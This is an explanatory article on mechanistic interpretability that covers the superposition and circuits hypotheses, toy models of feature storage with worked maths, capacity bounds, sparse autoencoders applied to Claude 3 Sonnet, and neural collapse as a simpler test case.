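# Superposition and Circuits in Neural Networks, and Collapsed Networks as a Simpler Test Case

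## What are features, circuits and collapse?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs are right. People choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that method from the weights and the intermediate numbers the network computes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to the researcher Chris Olah, who wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which show which pixels of an image most affect the output.

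Two hypotheses guide much of the field. The superposition hypothesis is about how a network stores information, and the circuits hypothesis is about how it computes. Explaining them requires a few terms.

### Layers, vectors and directions

A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Its output for one input is its activation vector, h. The length of h, d, is the layer's width, or number of dimensions, and each entry is the activation of one neuron.

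To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies h by a weight matrix W, a table with one row for each neuron of the next layer. It then adds a fixed offset b and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h′ = ReLU(Wh + b)

Suppose h is (2, 1) and one neuron in the next layer has weights (1, −3) and no offset. Its weighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. Another neuron in that layer, with weights (1, 1) and no offset, has a weighted sum of 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Without the ReLU, a stack of layers would amount to one matrix multiplication, so adding layers would not expand what the network can compute.

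A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into C classes. Its final weight matrix has a row for each class and produces C numbers, called logits. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

We can picture h as an arrow in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is an arrow v of length one. The dot product of v and h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far h extends along v. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

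A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's snout. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction, so the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several options. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, since an arbitrary mixture of cat and car would qualify. Counting only properties that people understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might use chemistry that no chemist has noticed yet. The paper provisionally defines features as properties that a sufficiently large network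 would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and it acknowledges that this is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that a feature's activation must affect what the network does, as well as track something in the input.

### Why researchers started with neurons

Single neurons were the obvious place to look for features. There are d of them per layer, and a researcher can simply collect the inputs that excite each one. The ReLU also gives a mathematical reason to look there. Without it, one could rotate every activation vector in a layer, undo the rotation in the next weight matrix, and get a network with entirely different neurons and exactly the same outputs, so the layer's axes would have no special meaning. A ReLU removes that freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the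 result a privileged basis. It makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

Early results were encouraging. Barez and colleagues describe visualisations from 2014 that showed edge detectors in the first layers of an image classifier and more complex patterns in deeper layers. Soon afterwards, they write, researchers found neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks and line length. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that they had found neurons that respond to curves in every non-trivial vision network they had examined carefully.

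They also reported a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it as strongly as possible showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all three. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and so are the connections between them. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

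Some researchers have since returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that act together across many texts. One group of six makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". On texts ending in "an", the model gave its top choice for the next word an average probability of 0.57. Switching off the six neurons shifted that probability by 0.42 on average. The shift was only 0.08 when the researchers kept the six, plus four that matter for a large share of all texts, and switched off the other 86,000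 or so neurons in the same layers.

So small groups of neurons can be real working parts, but Shilov and colleagues found that such groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of the texts they held back for testing. They also mention a 2026 proposal by Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, that much polysemanticity is only apparent and comes from a neuron generalising over related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated patterns have a single meaning that people have failed to spot.

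### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is that the layer has to store more features than it has neurons, so the features must share neurons. But a very small example shows that a neuron can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough neurons for all its features.

A layer might have two neurons and two features, "cat" and "car". If the cat direction is (1, 0) and the car direction is (0, 1), each neuron has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the cat direction (0.71, 0.71) and the car direction (−0.71, 0.71), and the two neurons then behave as follows.

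| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| a car | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 0 | 1.41 |

Both neurons now respond to both features, so anyone who inspected either neuron alone would call it polysemantic. Neuron 1 is zero when cat and car appear together, just as it is when neither appears. But the two directions are still orthogonal (at right angles), since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The dot product of h with the cat direction is therefore exactly 1 whenever there is a cat, with or without a car. No information is lost, because two dimensions have room for two orthogonal features.

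Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue that a definition of superposition must refer to the angles between feature directions, which rotation preserves, rather than to the responses of neurons, which depend on the choice of axes. The example omits the ReLU, which would change the −0.71 to zero. It fits best where no activation function singles out the axes, as in the running total that a language model passes from layer to layer.

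The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists two ways besides rotation that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may compose its representations without having separate features at all. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons.

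Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained network. They also caution that in one earlier study, the inputs that most excited a randomly chosen direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those that most excited a trained neuron. Researchers therefore learn rather little from seeing a pattern in a neuron's top inputs alone.

### The two hypotheses

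According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions from which the features' values can still be recovered. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., Distill, March 2020) used the word "superposition" to describe how InceptionV1 spreads a car detector's signal over neurons in the next layer that mostly respond to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) later gave the hypothesis its present form and produced the effect in small networks trained on artificial data.

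*Zoom In* also proposes the circuits hypothesis, which it labels speculative. The hypothesis is that a network's computation can be broken into understandable subgraphs, called circuits, whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them.

The nodes of a circuit are features, so misidentifying the features gives the wrong circuit. If each feature corresponds to a single neuron, researchers can read the strength of a connection directly from the weight matrix. But if features share neurons, each entry in the matrix mixes parts of many connections, and researchers have to separate the features before they can read the circuit.

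Researchers build on both ideas, though neither is settled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists features and circuits among many researchers' working assumptions, and Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

### Thousands of images, ten points

Collapse comes from a different line of research, on how classifiers behave late in training. For example, a network might be trained to sort pictures of handwritten digits into ten classes, with 5,000 training pictures of each digit. Each of the 50,000 pictures corresponds to a point in the activation space of the last hidden layer. At first these points form ten loose clouds, one for each digit. If training continues long after the network classifies practically every training picture correctly, the clouds shrink until all 5,000 pictures of a digit sit at almost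 the same point.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reported this across seven image datasets and three network designs, and named it neural collapse. Each of the ten points is a class mean, the average activation vector of all inputs of one class. The shrinking comes with three other regularities in how the class means and the final weights are arranged.

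Collapse can happen before the last hidden layer. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured the spread within classes at every depth of several image classifiers and found that almost all of the reduction happens in the earlier layers. The exception was CIFAR100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, where the spread did not clearly fall during training. They measured this on training images, so the picture of ten points describes images the network has already seen. When collapse happens early, the layers after it (the tail) receive in effect only C different inputs.

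### The missing answer key

In most trained networks, nobody knows which features are present or which circuits connect them, so a researcher who proposes an interpretation has no known answer to check it against. Olah and colleagues remarked in 2020 that the field had no shared sense of how to evaluate its results. Researchers have since developed many scores, but these measure correctness only indirectly, and the few settings where the right answer is known show how poorly they can do so.

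Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild activation vectors by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that the learned directions are the features. A natural score is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt vectors capture. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from known features. Three of them captured 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On a real network, researchers could have computed the first figure but not the second. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that the true quality of a sparse autoencoder can be calculated only on synthetic models.

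Circuits have a similar problem. The usual test is to keep the proposed circuit, replace the signals everywhere else (with activations from another input, averages or zeros), and measure how well the network's output is preserved. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored better on this test reproduced the model's answers less well.

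They repeated the exercise on ten networks built to contain a known mechanism. In one of these, with zeros as the replacement, the score ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 72% of the pairs that compared the known circuit with an altered version. In those pairs, the circuit ranked higher matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. They judged which circuit was better by its agreement with the network's answers on fresh inputs, which is itself a test of behaviour. Two circuits could agree equally well and work differently, so these figures may understate the problem.

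Artificial test cases are limited by their designers' assumptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, assumes that features occur independently, which they do not in real data. Failure on such a case counts against a method, but a method may succeed because the designer's assumptions suited it. Networks trained on records of chess or Othello games are more realistic test cases, since the rules determine what is on the board at every move. Shi and colleagues note, however, that the list of properties to look for is still incomplete, and the network may represent others.

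A collapsed classifier is attractive for the same reason. It learns from real images by ordinary training, and researchers don't choose its features in advance. But at a collapsed layer, the activation vector of a training image encodes little more than the image's class, which we already know from its label.

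## How can a layer store more features than it has dimensions?

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If a layer gives directions to more than d features, some of those directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, an error called interference. Sharing dimensions helps only if the interference harms the network's performance less than dropping the extra features would. That depends mainly on how often the features are active and on how the next step reads them.

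Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a network small enough to inspect completely. Much of the later theory is about the same network or a close variant.

### The toy model

The network compresses a list of n feature values into d numbers and then outputs an estimate of the original list. The researchers generate the inputs themselves, so they know what the features are. Each value f_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. At S = 0.9, each feature is active on a tenth of the inputs.

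Encoding is a single matrix multiplication, h = Wf, in which column w_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Decoding uses the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped (Wᵀ), then an offset b and a ReLU:

f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Written out for one feature, this is

f̂_i = ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features. If training shrinks a column to length zero, the network no longer stores that feature.

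Training adjusts W and b to make the average of the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σ I_i (f_i − f̂_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i, which stands in for how much worse a network would do on a real task if it got that feature wrong. For example, a floppy-ear detector matters a lot for telling dog breeds apart.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs (pairs of opposite directions). At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the d most important features at every sparsity, where d is the number of dimensions.

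The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active. If feature i has the value 1 and the offsets are zero, the decoder's output for another feature j is ReLU(w_i · w_j). When the overlap w_i · w_j is negative, this output is zero, which is correct, so the overlap adds nothing to the loss. A linear decoder would output the negative value, which would increase the loss. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the average loss.

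This also explains why the pentagon comes last. At most four directions fit in a plane with no two less than 90 degrees apart, and two antipodal pairs achieve this. With a fifth feature, some overlaps have to be positive. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, and the network needs a negative offset to push the resulting false reading below zero. The offset also lowers the true readings, so the directions have to be longer to compensate. A squared length of 1.45 and an offset of −0.45 make the readings exact for a lone feature at full strength, but the same feature at half strength comes out as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

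### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, a layer stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 |
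| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. When both features are active they cancel, and the decoder reports that neither is there. The expected squared error for each feature is therefore p². A standard way to score a decoder is R², which is 1 minus the error divided by the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. The variance of a feature that is 1 with probability p is p(1 − p), so

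R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.75 at p = 0.2 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. As features become rarer, the network comes closer to storing two of them in one dimension without loss.

A linear decoder does no better when features are rarer. The R² of the best straight-line prediction of f₁ from h is their squared correlation. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ and h is v, and the variance of h is 2v because both features contribute to it. So R² = v²/(v × 2v) = 1/2, whatever p is. The decoder is limited because a line that rises as h goes from 0 to 1 must also fall as h goes from 0 to −1, so its estimate of f₁ changes whenever the second feature is active.

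The alternative to sharing is to store f₁ exactly and always answer 0 for f₂, which has an expected error of p. Sharing has a total expected error of 2p², since both features are wrong when both are active, so it is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with the alternative. Shi and colleagues note that this comparison is slightly unfair to the alternative, because guessing the average for f₂ is better than guessing 0. Guessing the average lowers the alternative's error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3.

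The same arithmetic explains the sudden changes in the toy model. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and sharing the dimension gives (1 + I)p². If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives the lowest loss only when p is below 1/11. The best choice jumps from dropping the second feature to sharing where the two loss curves cross, and Elhage and colleagues call such a jump a phase change. To look for it, they trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features are active from 100% down to 1%. The trained networks switched between dropping the second feature, sharing, and giving it the whole dimension at roughly the points predicted from the calculated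 losses.

Several groups have reproduced these basic results, with some corrections. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature network exactly for the case without offsets. He found that some of the boundaries are gradual, with the best weights changing smoothly from one arrangement to the other. He also found an arrangement the original analysis had missed. When both features are important and often active, the network may give them nearly the same weight, about 0.71, and so confuse them. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the map of phases is quite different with other activation functions.

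A network can also appear to use superposition because it was trained too briefly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a rerun with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have had its own dimension. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still seemed to share dimensions. Features that rare appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly, and training had stopped too early.

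### A definition that depends on the decoder

Elhage and colleagues originally defined superposition by geometry alone, as having more feature directions than the dimensions can keep independent. That says nothing about whether anyone can get the features back out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a definition with two conditions. Choose a tolerance ε. A set of features is in superposition if

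1. the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

The first condition rules out the rotated "cat" and "car" features, whose directions do not overlap. The second rules out a layer that assigns directions to a thousand features but mixes them so much that they cannot be recovered.

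Whether features are in superposition can depend on which decoders are allowed, and the definition doesn't specify this. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two features in one dimension are in superposition for a ReLU decoder once p is below about 0.048. They never are for a linear decoder, because its R² stays at 1/2. Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if some linear decoder meets the tolerance, and non-linearly superposed if only other decoders do. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear decoder, known as a probe, to labelled examples. Shi and colleagues warn that a feature may be present even when its probe scores poorly.

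The definition also doesn't require n to be larger than d. Two overlapping features in a layer with a hundred dimensions would qualify. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension. In the two-feature example, this number is 2 for a ReLU decoder when the features are rare enough. The superposition hypothesis requires it to be above 1.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

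If a layer has more features than dimensions, some of the feature directions must overlap, and we can calculate the minimum overlap. We give all n directions length one and collect their dot products in the n-by-n matrix G = WᵀW. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a direction with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to n.

The argument uses the eigenvalues of G, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. They have three useful properties:

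- They add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is n.
- At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions live in only d dimensions.
- Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of G.

If d numbers have to add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/d, and it is then d × (n/d)² = n²/d. So the squared entries of G add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal accounts for n of that, and the rest is overlap between different features:

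Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d

The sum counts each pair twice. For five directions in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The pentagon meets it exactly, so no other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane has less total squared overlap. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a squared overlap of 0.095 each, and two at 144 degrees, with 0.655 each. That makes 1.5 per direction and 7.5 for all five.

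Spread over many pairs, the unavoidable overlap is small. Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared overlap, and its square root is a floor for the largest overlap in any arrangement, known as the Welch bound:

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this floor is 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of more than 88 degrees. With a million features it would rise only to about 0.032, so the number of features barely affects it.

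The number of features does matter for a linear decoder. Shi and colleagues show that when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the best linear decoder leaves at least n − d features' worth of variance unexplained, whichever directions are chosen. For two features in one dimension, this is half the total variance, which matches the earlier R² of 1/2.

The overlap sums can also be used to measure each feature's share of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues divide 1 by the total squared overlap of a feature's unit direction with all the directions, including itself. A feature in an antipodal pair has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and one in a pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and the shares clustered at a few simple fractions, including 1/2, 2/5, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.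 The features had formed small regular shapes at right angles to one another, so each feature interfered only with others in its own shape.

These shapes resemble the solutions to an old physics problem about how electrons spread out on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model, and work on variants supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic output tends to put many features in one large group instead of many small shapes.

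### How many features can be active at once

Small overlaps between pairs can still add up. With overlaps of 0.03, a hundred active features add a hundred small errors to the reading of any other feature. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.03 × √100 = 0.3. If they are all positive, the total is 3, far more than the signal. Average-case and worst-case guarantees therefore differ greatly.

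In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove results of both kinds for the toy model's decoder. They simplify the task by making each feature 0 or 1 and requiring only that the decoder identify which features are active. If features are active independently at random and the directions are well spread, the decoder gets all of them right with high probability as long as the average number active is small compared with d/log n. The log n appears because all n readings must be right, and an error somewhere is more likely when there are more features. If the decoder must work for every possible combination of active features, the limit falls to about √d.

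One of their examples shows how the worst case arises. It has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 or −1/7, the smallest overlap the Welch bound allows. With three active features, the reading for an inactive feature is at most 3/7 and the reading for an active one is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between the two separates them. With four, an inactive feature's reading can reach 4/7 and an active one's can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. But they also show an input with six active features that the decoder gets entirely right, because enough of the errors cancel.

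These limits describe rates of growth, and the constants in the proofs are conservative. With 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 features and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the average-case theorem guarantees success only when fewer than four features are active on average, even if the overlaps are as small as possible. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a similar average-case result for features read by dot product alone, with directions drawn at random. Simulations with 40,000 trials per setting suggested that a sharper approximation predicts the actual failure rate well when failures are rare.

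A more powerful decoder can work with fewer dimensions than a linear decoder needs in the worst case. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a single linear decoder that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². Compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, needs a width of only about k log(n/k). Its decoders search for a small set of active features that would account for h, usually by correcting an estimate repeatedly. A single matrix multiplication cannot perform this search.

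| Inputs the decoder must handle | Decoder | Width needed for k active features |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all random inputs | Dot products, then a ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | about k log n |
| A set of k features fixed in advance, with high probability | Dot products (Vompa) | about k log n |
| Every combination of k features | Dot products, then a ReLU (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | about k² for the best arrangements |
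| Every combination of k features | One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | nearly k², times a logarithm |
| Every combination of k features | Search for a sparse explanation | about k log(n/k) |

Vompa points out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do this repeated decoding. A language model might therefore use features packed too densely for any single linear decoder to recover.

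Some statements about capacity seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about sparsity. If the number of active features k is fixed, the total number of features n can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. If each feature is instead active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features also raises the average number active, and Elhage and colleagues derive from compressed sensing that n can then grow only in proportion to d. Ignoring a constant factor, their formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%.

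Training seems to reach roughly the same limit. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, an average of 50 of them active at a time. Although all the features were equally important and equally frequent, narrow networks stored one group with directions of ordinary length and dropped the rest almost completely. The stored group grew smoothly as width increased, until it included every feature. Even the narrow networks always stored more features than they had dimensions.

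The critical width, at which all the features fit, grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. A wider layer can store more features because a dropped feature adds the same loss at any width, while the interference around a stored feature shrinks as the width grows. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and extra width helps little. Above it, Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls roughly as 1/d. The critical width is larger when some features are much more frequent than others, and in narrow networks the frequent features are more likely to get a direction.

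### Features that occur together

The theory above assumes that features are independent, but real features are often correlated. For example, an image that contains fur is more likely to contain ears. In the two-feature example, correlation changes the chance that both features are active, which is p² when they are independent. If the two features never occur together, that chance is zero and the decoder is always right. If they always occur together, h is always zero and carries no information about either feature.

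The toy model that Elhage and colleagues studied behaved this way. It placed features that never occur together in opposite directions. It placed features that always occur together at right angles if there was room, and in neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, two such features merged into a single direction that represented roughly their sum but not their difference. In an experiment with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, all six features stayed distinct when each was active on less than about 5% of inputs. All three pairs had merged by the time that share reached 25% to 50%.

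*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. The features may rarely occur together, so sharing rarely causes interference, or they may be related, in which case the overlap reflects how they are related. Prieto and colleagues studied the second case with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained the toy model to compress and reconstruct these lists. Each word was a feature, so the researchers knew all the features, but the correlations between them came from the text.

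Interference could help here. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, and their directions overlapped positively, so "December" strengthened the reading of "Christmas". If "December" appeared alone, the negative offset and the ReLU could suppress the false reading of "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network restored the word better from the whole passage than from an input containing only that word. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, R² was above 0.5 in passages and close to zero when each word was alone.

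Linear decoders can also recover features better when the features are correlated. The R² of 1/2 applied to independent features. If the values of correlated features effectively lie in a d-dimensional space, a linear decoder can recover them all, even when n is larger than d. Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.98 for the twelve months, although no month's direction was at right angles to all the others. The months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages.

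How far a network relies on this depends on its width and training. At a width of 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Storing n features separately takes about n units of squared weight, while storing only the d main patterns of co-occurrence takes d units, so the penalty favours the second method. One network of width 800 used both methods. A linear decoder was enough to reach a threshold of R² = 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach it.

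Prieto and colleagues also show that a circle or other orderly shape can appear without any superposition. They trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using no pair of cities more than once. A linear decoder recovered each city's coordinates from its activation vector with an R² of 0.98, so plotting the cities along the decoder's directions produced a map of the United States. The network had stored two quantities, roughly latitude and longitude, and their values gave the map its shape.

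## Do trained networks really store features this way?

Researchers don't know a trained language model's features in advance, as they do with the toy model, so the evidence about how it stores them is indirect. That evidence bears on three separate claims: that some features are directions, that a layer has more features than dimensions, and that the network uses the directions researchers recover. If a layer stored only ten features, at right angles in a hundred dimensions, and later layers ignored all ten, the first claim would be true and the other two false.

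### Word senses and French neurons

Some early evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts the word appears in. Even a word with several senses, like "tie", has only one vector. Shi and colleagues recount that in 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, for a simplified model of text, that this vector is roughly a sum of one vector per sense, with more weight on frequent senses. Arora's group recovered the sense vectors by sparse coding, which looks for a large set of directions such that each data point can be written as a combination of only a few of them.

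The senses of a word can add up as directions in its embedding, and a sparse method can separate them. But the embedding contains all of those senses at once, whatever sentence the word appears in. Superposition in a layer relies on most features being absent from most inputs, and we can't test that condition with embeddings.

Probes test whether properties of the input can be read from a working network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested a layer's activations for properties such as a sentence's length or a word's grammatical category, and often found them. But many properties of the input can also be read from networks with random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that training put the property there or that the network uses it.

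In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested for more than a hundred properties in the Pythia family of language models, using probes restricted to a few neurons at a time. In middle layers they found single neurons that detected French text or program code. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Early layers looked more like superposition. Single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases, and for one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons identified it almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, though they did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues note that the neurons may instead respond to finer properties that occur together only in the compound word.

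### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It works in two steps. An encoder turns h into m numbers, and a decoder uses them to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Vz + c

The entries of z are called latents, which keeps them distinct from the features they are supposed to match. Column v_i of V is the direction of latent i. Researchers choose m, typically 16 to 64 times the layer's width d. Training minimises the average of

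L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_i |v_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor |v_i|, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making z_i tiny and v_i long.

The penalty is needed because overlapping directions can rebuild the same vector in many ways. For example, three unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero. The autoencoder can therefore rebuild h = v₁ with the latents (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1), or any (1 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0, since the extra amounts cancel. The penalty is λ(1 + 3t), which is smallest at t = 0, where only one latent is active.

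The penalty also makes the readings too small. If the direction is right and the feature's true strength is 1, the loss for a reading z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Some later designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k largest for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

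By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had produced readable latents in small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. They trained three autoencoders of different sizes on activations from halfway through the model.

| Latents | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Latents left, roughly |
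|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, another to brain science and another to transit infrastructure. Many responded to the same idea in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on activations from text. When the researchers changed a latent's value inside the model, the model's output often changed in the way the latent's label suggested.

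This was encouraging because the superposition hypothesis predicts that a layer's activations are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, and researchers using a method built on that prediction found directions that people could understand. If activations had no such structure, it would be surprising to find a latent that responded to both text about one particular bridge and pictures of it.

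But the researchers chose the number of latents, so that number does not measure how many features the model has. Any autoencoder with more latents than dimensions will also have overlapping directions. Templeton and colleagues picked their main examples for being easy to interpret. They also said their collection was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents captured what the model computes.

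### Polysemantic neurons with capacity to spare

Chance, like the rotation of feature directions, can make neurons polysemantic in a layer with room for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on small networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, then kept both features on that neuron even though others were free. The result is called incidental polysemanticity.

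Sharing neurons can also protect information. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, considered dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. If dropout removes a fifth of the neurons in each of ten layers, a code with no redundancy loses a fifth of its remaining capacity at each layer and keeps only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the original. A code that spreads information over many neurons can repair the damage at each layer and keep about 80%. Marshall and Kirchner found that activations varied along fewer directions in image networks trained with more dropout, as they would expect from a more redundant code.

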